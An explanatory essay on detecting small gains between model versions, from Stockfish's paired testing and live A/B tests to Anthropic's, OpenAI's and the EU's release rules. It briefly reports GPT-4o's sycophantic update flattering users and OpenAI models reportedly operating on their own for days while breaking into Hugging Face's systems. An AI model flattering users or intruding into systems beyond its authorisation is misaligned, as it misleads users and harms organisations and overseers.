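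Each change has to pass twice, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains. The first test gives each side 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and the second gives six times as much. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses, in normalised Elo:

| Type of change | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| New idea | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
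| Simplification of the code | −1.75 and 0.25 | −1.75 and 0.25 |

Developers of weaker engines use wider limits, such as 0 and 10, because they can still find large gains. Stockfish's developers have already found most of the large gains, so they need tests that can detect smaller gains.

A new idea that has no effect at either speed has only about a one in 1,700 chance of passing both tests. An idea worth 2 points passes both about 77% of the time. This balance suits a project that continually tests new ideas, most of them useless, and can accept losing some good ones.

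### Openings that produce fewer draws

Two versions of a strong engine will usually draw from a balanced opening, and a draw gives little evidence of which is better. Fishtest therefore starts games from openings that favour White. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. A slightly better engine can win with White and draw with Black.

Fishtest treats each pair of games as one result. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241222-1426* (2024) describes a version of Stockfish that played 109,216 short games, or 54,608 pairs, against the old one. It won 13,539 pairs, lost 13,158 and tied the rest, a gain of about 1.4 ordinary Elo, which was enough to pass. Pairing halved the variance compared with treating every game as independent, because an advantage that comes only from the opening cancels out. At that variance, a fixed-size test for a 2-Elo gain would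 take about 86,000 games instead of 160,000.

An opening can also be too unbalanced. PavelChess played a match between two copies of the engine, one of which could examine twice as many positions per move. The stronger copy still lost 122 of 1,000 games, which suggests that about a quarter of the 500 openings were lost for one side regardless of skill. Such openings are like benchmark questions that every model gets wrong. A project developer replied that the team was tracking the issue but saw no urgent need to change the set. Pohl, who compiles openings of this kind, recommends switching to a less unbalanced set when fewer than 45% of games are drawn, because a larger advantage shrinks the measured differences between engines.

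### Checking the whole line

Stockfish's rules for simplifications allow biocreep. A simplification that reduces the engine's true strength by 0.75 points of normalised Elo passes each test half the time. In September 2025, a version with one simplification played 374,270 long games, lost 135 more than it won and still passed, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250902-1841* (2025). Accepting it was reasonable, since shorter code is easier to improve and the measured loss was tiny. But twenty changes that each lose a quarter of a point would together lose 5 points.

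Contributors sometimes use the looser limits for changes that aren't simplifications. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) records that the project removed one such change in May 2026. It had passed the looser test at long time controls but not at short ones. Because it was a meaningful code change, it should have been tested with the stricter limits.

Small gains can also fail the test individually, so contributors may combine two trivial changes that failed with positive or nearly positive scores and test them together. The limit of two keeps people from combining failed changes until some combination passes by luck.

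Regression tests compare the current version with an older release and so measure the total effect of all the changes since. Guier's post in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) reports two such tests, which put the version of 30 November 2025 ahead of Stockfish 17 by 44.8 and 40.5 Elo, each to within 1.3 points. The previous tests had shown leads of 32 and 29. Most of the individual changes were worth less than 2 points, but their combined effect was easy to detect. When Stockfish 18 came out in January 2026, the project reported a gain of up to 46 points over Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 19 later gained up to another 44.

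Adding up the measured gains of individual changes would overstate the total gain. A poster in *ELO calculations can be confusing*, a discussion among chess programmers, explains that the sum includes only tests that passed, and luck tends to have inflated those results. Playing the new version directly against the old release avoids this bias.

The match still has to be long enough to detect a small gain. In *Stockfish 5 months progress?*, Uski reported that a version from August 2025 had won 99 games and lost 100 in a 400-game match against one from March, and concluded that there had been no progress. Another member objected that 400 games were too few. The objection was right, since the standard error was about 12 Elo. Uski had better evidence in a regression test of 60,000 games, which also showed no progress.

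Fixed references also need replacing eventually. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) describes an outside check in which every development version played 20,000 games against Stockfish 14. Newer tests use Stockfish 15. When a reference changes, running some versions against both the old and new ones helps connect the two series of results.

A fixed reference also can't reveal a loss under conditions that nobody tests. In November 2024, the project removed a change after a test with very long games showed a loss, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241113-1909* (2024). In ordinary long games, the loss was only about 0.34 Elo after more than 680,000 games. A language model may similarly keep the same score on short questions while getting worse in conversations that last for hours.

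### Tests on live traffic

A staged release with random assignment is an easy way to get a large sample, but detecting small effects still takes very large groups. For example, detecting a rise in the share of satisfied users from 80% to 80.5% with 80% power takes about 100,000 users per group.

Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends starting with employees or volunteers, then giving the new version to 1% of ordinary users, then 5%, then 10%. This limits the damage from a bad version, but the early stages can detect only large changes. For a product with a million users and a control group of the same size as the test group:

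| Share with the new version | Users per group | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.7 points |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.5 points |

A clean result at 1% therefore rules out a disaster and little else.

The test becomes much more sensitive if it includes only users whom the change could affect. When Microsoft's search engine Bing introduced a weather answer, the first analysis found no effect because most users never asked about the weather. The team then had the system record which users in the control group would have seen the answer, and compared only those with the users in the other group who did see it. If a new model raises satisfaction from 80% to 85%, but only for the 10% of users who write code, the overall gain is half a percentage point and takes about 100,000 users per group to detect. A test of only the users who write code needs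 about 900 of them per group, which can be found among about 9,000 users per group.

Random assignment can go wrong by chance or because of faulty software. Microsoft checks whether the two groups differed before the experiment, which helps when a result looks implausible. It also warns about shared components, because if the old and new models both learn from the new one's data, the old one improves too and the measured gain shrinks.

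In one Microsoft News experiment, a configuration error removed the search box for both groups of users. Satisfaction fell sharply in both, but comparing them showed no difference. Microsoft found the fault only by comparing them with a third group that was unaffected by the experiment's code.

Developers want to watch results as they come in so they can stop a harmful rollout. But if they check an ordinary test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. With 20 checks, it rises to about 25%. A developer who plans five checks can restore the 5% rate by requiring a lead of 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96. Tests that remain valid no matter when or how often people look need a much higher threshold. Kotawala found that the threshold roughly doubled, which left one more of the MMLU-Pro pairs unresolved.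 For stopping a rollout that seems harmful, the stricter thresholds are often unnecessary, because a false alarm only delays the rollout.

A long-term holdout group is the live equivalent of a fixed reference. The company keeps a small random group of users on the old version for several releases. If five releases each raise satisfaction by 0.3 points, a test of any one release with 100,000 users per group will probably miss the gain. Detecting the total gain of 1.5 points takes only about 11,000 users per group.

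Users in a holdout miss every improvement, and the company has to keep an old model running and fix its security problems. If the system identifies people by browser cookies, a user who clears them may land in the other group, which makes the groups more alike over time. Companies should therefore assign users by account and release them from the holdout after a fixed period.

### When users liked the worse version

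In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when it should not have. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before release, the new version did well against the old one on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small live test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers, however, felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it trusted the evaluation and live test results over the testers' judgment. It finished the rollout on 25 April, tried to limit the sycophancy with new instructions to the model two days later, and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

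Adding more users to the live test wouldn't have solved the problem, because people often like flattery at first and a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI had also trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Since those ratings also reflect users' approval, a live test that relied on approval was likely to favour the new version.

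OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when live tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users to give feedback before release, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes address the failure, but an evaluation for sycophancy won't detect other unwanted traits that users like.

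### When the servers changed and the model did not

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one fault sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third came from a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most likely next word.

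Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and an initial rollout to a small group. These checks missed the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users' complaints were confusing because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations where users had met the problems.

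The routing fault shows how an average can hide a serious problem. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if every affected request had failed, an overall success rate of 80% would have dropped only to about 79.4%, and detecting that drop would take around 62,000 requests per group. The effect was much larger for affected users, because the system tended to keep sending them to the same wrong servers. On 29 August, an unrelated change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests.

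Comparing Claude with its predecessor on healthy test servers could not have revealed this fault, because the model hadn't changed. Sending the same questions to each group of production servers would have exposed the faulty group. Anthropic said it would develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, run quality checks continuously on its production systems, and build tools to investigate complaints faster without weakening privacy.

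## How release rules use earlier models

A developer can withdraw a model that flatters users after a few days, but a model that helps people build weapons may do harm before anyone notices. Many developers have therefore published rules on what they will test, and when, before they release a new model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research group GovAI, counts twelve companies with such rules, starting with Anthropic in September 2023.

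A release rule can be absolute or relative. An absolute rule depends on whether the new model reaches a level of ability that the developer defined in advance as dangerous. A relative rule depends on whether the new model is riskier than one the developer has already accepted.

Suppose the 500 questions in the running example measure a dangerous ability, and the developer has set the danger level at 85%. The new model scores 82%, and the upper 95% limit for its true score is 84.8%, so it just passes the absolute rule. If the developer instead uses a relative rule, accepting a new model only if the test rules out a rise of 2 points or more, the same model fails, because the observed rise is exactly 2 points and the true rise could be nearly 5.

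A new model can also pass the relative rule but fail the absolute one. If both models score 84% on 2,000 questions, the test rules out a rise of more than about 1.3 points, so the new model passes the relative rule. It fails the absolute rule because its true score could be 85.3%.

| | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed level of ability | A model the developer has already assessed in full |
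| Main tests | Hard tasks near the danger level, expert attempts to bring out the model's full ability, trials with a no-AI group | The same tests on both models, compared question by question |
| What the developer has to know | Which result means danger | That the earlier model was acceptably safe |

Relative tests take less work than absolute ones because nobody has to decide which score is dangerous, but any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the new one. Developers often combine the two. They use a quick relative test to decide whether a model needs a full assessment, and an absolute standard to judge the result of that assessment.

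### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) combined them in this way. A preliminary assessment compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. The new model needed a comprehensive assessment of its own if it was "notably more capable", which meant at least one of two things:

- Its effective compute in the risky areas was at least four times as high.
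- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute measures a performance gain by the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a model does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have done with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times the baseline's, even if the gain came from better algorithms. Anthropic had no such measure for improvements made after the main training, so it counted calendar months.

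The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. The policy required no further testing below the trigger.

It matters a lot that the reference was the last *fully assessed* model rather than the predecessor. Suppose each new version has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The ratios to the last fully assessed model are then 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1, so the fourth version passes the threshold of 4 and triggers a full assessment. If each version were compared with its predecessor instead, the ratio would stay at 1.5 and never trigger one.

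The full assessment was absolute. Anthropic had to identify the likely threats, test whether the model lacked the necessary skills, try to bring out those skills with tools a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, just as an inconclusive result in an equivalence test does not count as a pass.

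Anthropic originally set the interval at three months, but extended it to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods. Under the old rule, the most recent round was three days late, and some evaluations left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). These problems are a decent argument for testing less often, because a rushed test that underestimates a model can be worse than a later one that doesn't.

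The first version of the policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic dropped that number because its methods could not predict performance confidently enough to support it.

### From single releases to a schedule

By early 2026, the absolute question had become hard to answer. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But Anthropic acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like, as it had already said in the system cards (safety reports published with new models) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

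Anthropic responded by adding a relative rule. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This made Opus 4.5 a fixed reference. To decide whether a report is due, Anthropic only has to test whether a new model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is much easier than agreeing on whether it has crossed the threshold.

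Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy and moved the main safety analysis from single models to a schedule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models and the internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report does not accompany each release. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis in two cases:

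- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days.

The new trigger replaces the old one's number with the word "significantly", which Anthropic interprets itself. The reference has changed too. An analysis in a system card counts as public, so if Anthropic analyses the risks of each release in its system card, the reference moves forward every time. A long series of small gains might then never trigger a separate analysis, and the total gain would have to be caught in the scheduled reports.

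Since July 2026, a Risk Report has only had to describe the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that its teams could be more thorough and wouldn't have to add last-minute developments. A model released the day after that date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report, unless it is different enough to trigger a separate analysis. In the next report, Anthropic has to review any decision it made in the meantime to use a riskier internal model.

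Earlier models also serve as evidence in these reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that the current models have no severe hidden misalignment, and one of them is the company's experience with previous models. This is reasonable evidence, but limited. If ten earlier models had all turned out sound, and we generously treated them as independent draws from the same process, the chance of a serious fault in the next one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The report lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

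The same report shows that risk can change independently of ability. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic considered its unreleased Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Claude Mythos 5, but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview. It still raised its rating of the risk that its models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to a series of recent security incidents involving its models rather than a jump in scores.

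The August report also downgraded Anthropic's February assessment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the company did so because its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Comparing two models could not have revealed this, because the fault was in the filters around them. A periodic review found it, but the filters had been off for longer than the six months Anthropic now allows between reports.

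The schedule also relies heavily on Anthropic's own account of its models, a weakness that GovAI notes alongside the gain in transparency. Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and also omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, requests it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer who can disagree with the method and still accept the conclusion is a useful check, and the policy could require outside review of every report.

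### Baselines hidden inside thresholds

Even an absolute threshold usually contains a comparison. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its policy that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

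That fixed date makes a large difference because the comparison then includes the combined gains of every model released since. Suppose each new model makes the specialist slightly less necessary. If each were compared with a world that already has its predecessor, every gain would look small and no model might ever cross the threshold.

A developer can also compare its model with competitors' models. If other companies already offer equally dangerous models, one more may add little risk. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis and allows it with conditions. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, but if the comparison plays a major role in a decision to do so, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

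These conditions are needed because every developer can make the same argument. If five companies in turn each release a model slightly riskier than the riskiest one available, each can truthfully claim to have added little, yet the level of risk rises with each release. Risk accumulates the same way across one developer's successive versions, but here no single company is responsible for the total.

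### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies to the speed of the whole line of models. A developer crosses it in one of two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For the second, Anthropic sets out a test with several parts:

1. AI abilities overall improve, or will foreseeably improve, at twice the baseline rate.
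2. The baseline is both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
4. If the trend continues, it will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

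Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

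A developer's ability to detect such a doubling in time depends on the noise in its measurements. Suppose an index of abilities normally rises 12 points a year, each model's score has an independent standard error of 2 points, and the normal rate is known exactly. Over two months, the index would rise 4 points instead of 2, but the standard error of the change would be 2.8 points, so the developer could not reliably detect the difference. It would need about eight months of data for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. If it released a model every two months, it would have released four at the faster rate by then.

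Using the fastest past period as the baseline may delay the alarm further. That period was probably fast partly by luck, just as the top score in a list of systems is partly luck, so doubling its rate is a higher bar than doubling the typical rate. The higher bar protects against false alarms, but a threshold meant to warn of runaway progress should arguably be set to favour early detection.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. The original definition referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, version 3.4 clarified that the rate of progress should be compared with the past rate, not with what the rate would be without AI. For example, if AI tools keep progress at its past rate of 12 points a year when it would otherwise have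 slowed to 6, the threshold is not crossed.

Its reason is that the threshold should mark the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady trend is not evidence of that. This makes sense for that purpose, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for half of its progress. If whatever was slowing that progress disappeared, the rate could double with little warning. Tracking both baselines would reveal this risk in advance.

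Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its recent statements support this. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report on a stock-market filing, says that Anthropic may soon reach the threshold but has not found that any current model does. In the filing, Anthropic also admits that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately.

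Revising a threshold while models are approaching it raises the same doubts as revising an index days after scoring a new model. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version of its rules, which helps. Judging new models by both the old and the new wording for a while would help more.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on absolute thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create entirely new ones. Each level has its own duties, which depend on the model's capability and not on how much it improved over the last model, so a small gain can trigger them and a large one may not.

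OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, also argues that more frequent releases require evaluations that can keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the resulting approach as a combination of automated tests and in-depth reviews. Automated tests are well suited to comparing a model with its predecessor, because running both on thousands of questions takes little effort, but they are less suited to deciding whether a model has reached a level defined by what it could do in the world.

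A score a few points above the previous model's could not have settled whether GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI first said that the model might have reached it. After more evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the decision brought stricter safeguards.

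The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the measurement. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity, and outside experts claimed that the company had left out required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) revisited the dispute in July, after OpenAI models reportedly operated on their own for days while breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threshold with two conditions needs a test for each, since a change in the second alone can move a model across the threshold.

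OpenAI changed its rules several times in 2026. In May, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The new document applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, to some in internal use. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

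By November, a model had to pass a safety review at each step from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company judges the model and its safeguards together, given what the model can access at that stage, so an unchanged model can need a new review. OpenAI accepts that this slows releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

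InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the latest proposal, in which OpenAI wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does.

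Perplexity is attractive for detecting small gains because it gives a graded score for every word, rather than marking each answer right or wrong. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that its scores are hard to compare between companies and that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Comparability is hardly a problem for two versions from one developer who uses the same text and program for both, but missing reasoning gains is a serious one. A new version could have the same perplexity as its predecessor and still be much more capable once it reasons at length, much as Astra gained 37 points from a change of harness. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal software.

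### The EU's safe reference model

Regulation now uses the relative approach too. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can manage the most serious risks under the EU's AI law. Developers who sign it can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

The exemption has three main conditions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the reference model must already have been shown to comply with the Code, and the new model must perform comparably on benchmarks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that the developer must apply similar safeguards to both models.

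A developer who meets the conditions saves a good deal of work:

- It no longer needs independent outside evaluators for the new model. The only other way to avoid this duty is to be unable to find a qualified one.
- It does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework and model report, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

The talk illustrates the idea with three Claude models trained at the same time. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and protects Sonnet and Haiku in a similar way, it has very little left to do for the two smaller ones. This is the easy case, because the reference model, Opus, is the most capable of the three and the others are probably well below it.

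The rule is hard to apply to a successor, because a successor is usually a little better than the reference. In the running example, the new model leads by 2 points. A developer might call this comparable performance because the lead isn't statistically significant, even though the true rise could be more than 5 points. The rule protects people only if "comparable" means that the test has ruled out a rise above a stated margin, just as a non-inferiority test rules out a loss above a stated margin.

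The exemption also depends on the reference model having gone through the full process itself. If a model could qualify by being similar to one that was itself exempted, a series of small changes could lead to a model very different from the last one fully assessed. The contractor chats show that someone also has to check that the safeguards are the same, because two models can get similar benchmark scores even if only one has its filter switched on.

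### How much testing a small update needs

One argument for lighter checks is that full assessments take a long time. Anthropic's earlier policy set a target of about a month for a comprehensive assessment. At that rate, a company that releases a model every two months and fully assesses each one would be assessing models for half the year, compared with two months if it did a full assessment every six months. The same experts could use the time saved to build better tests. Most small updates also change little, so most full assessments would produce the same result as the previous one.

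A developer has to know that an update is small before deciding to test it lightly. A test that would miss a 2-point rise four times out of five can't show that the update is small. The amount of extra training gives some indication, but a short round of fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot. Small rises also add up over many versions.

Lighter checks are least effective at catching new behaviour that appears without higher scores. A rule that requires a full assessment only when ability rises would have let GPT-4o's sycophantic update through.

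Supporters of lighter checks can reply that full assessments miss things too. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so a longer version of its usual process might have missed it as well. A small update therefore needs a different selection of tests. Checks on behaviour and on whether the safeguards are working are worth running on every release, because they are fairly cheap and cover what can change while ability stays the same. Expensive tests of dangerous abilities can wait for a larger gain or a fixed date, provided that the developer measures the gain from the last fully assessed model.

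How long a developer can wait between full assessments depends on what could reach users in the meantime. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and fully assesses every third one, which cuts the number of full assessments by two thirds. Assume also that the full assessment always finds a dangerous change that the light checks miss. Users would be exposed to that change for four months if it appeared in the first model of the three, two months if it appeared in the second and not at all if it appeared in the third, an average of two months.

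Two months of exposure may be acceptable for a model far below any threshold, but not for one just under it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, if a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were in place. A developer can likewise shorten the interval between full assessments as a model gets closer to a threshold. If the danger level is 85%, a model that scores 60% can go through several small updates between full assessments, but one that scores 82% should have a full assessment at every update, because another 2-point gain would bring it within a point of the danger level.
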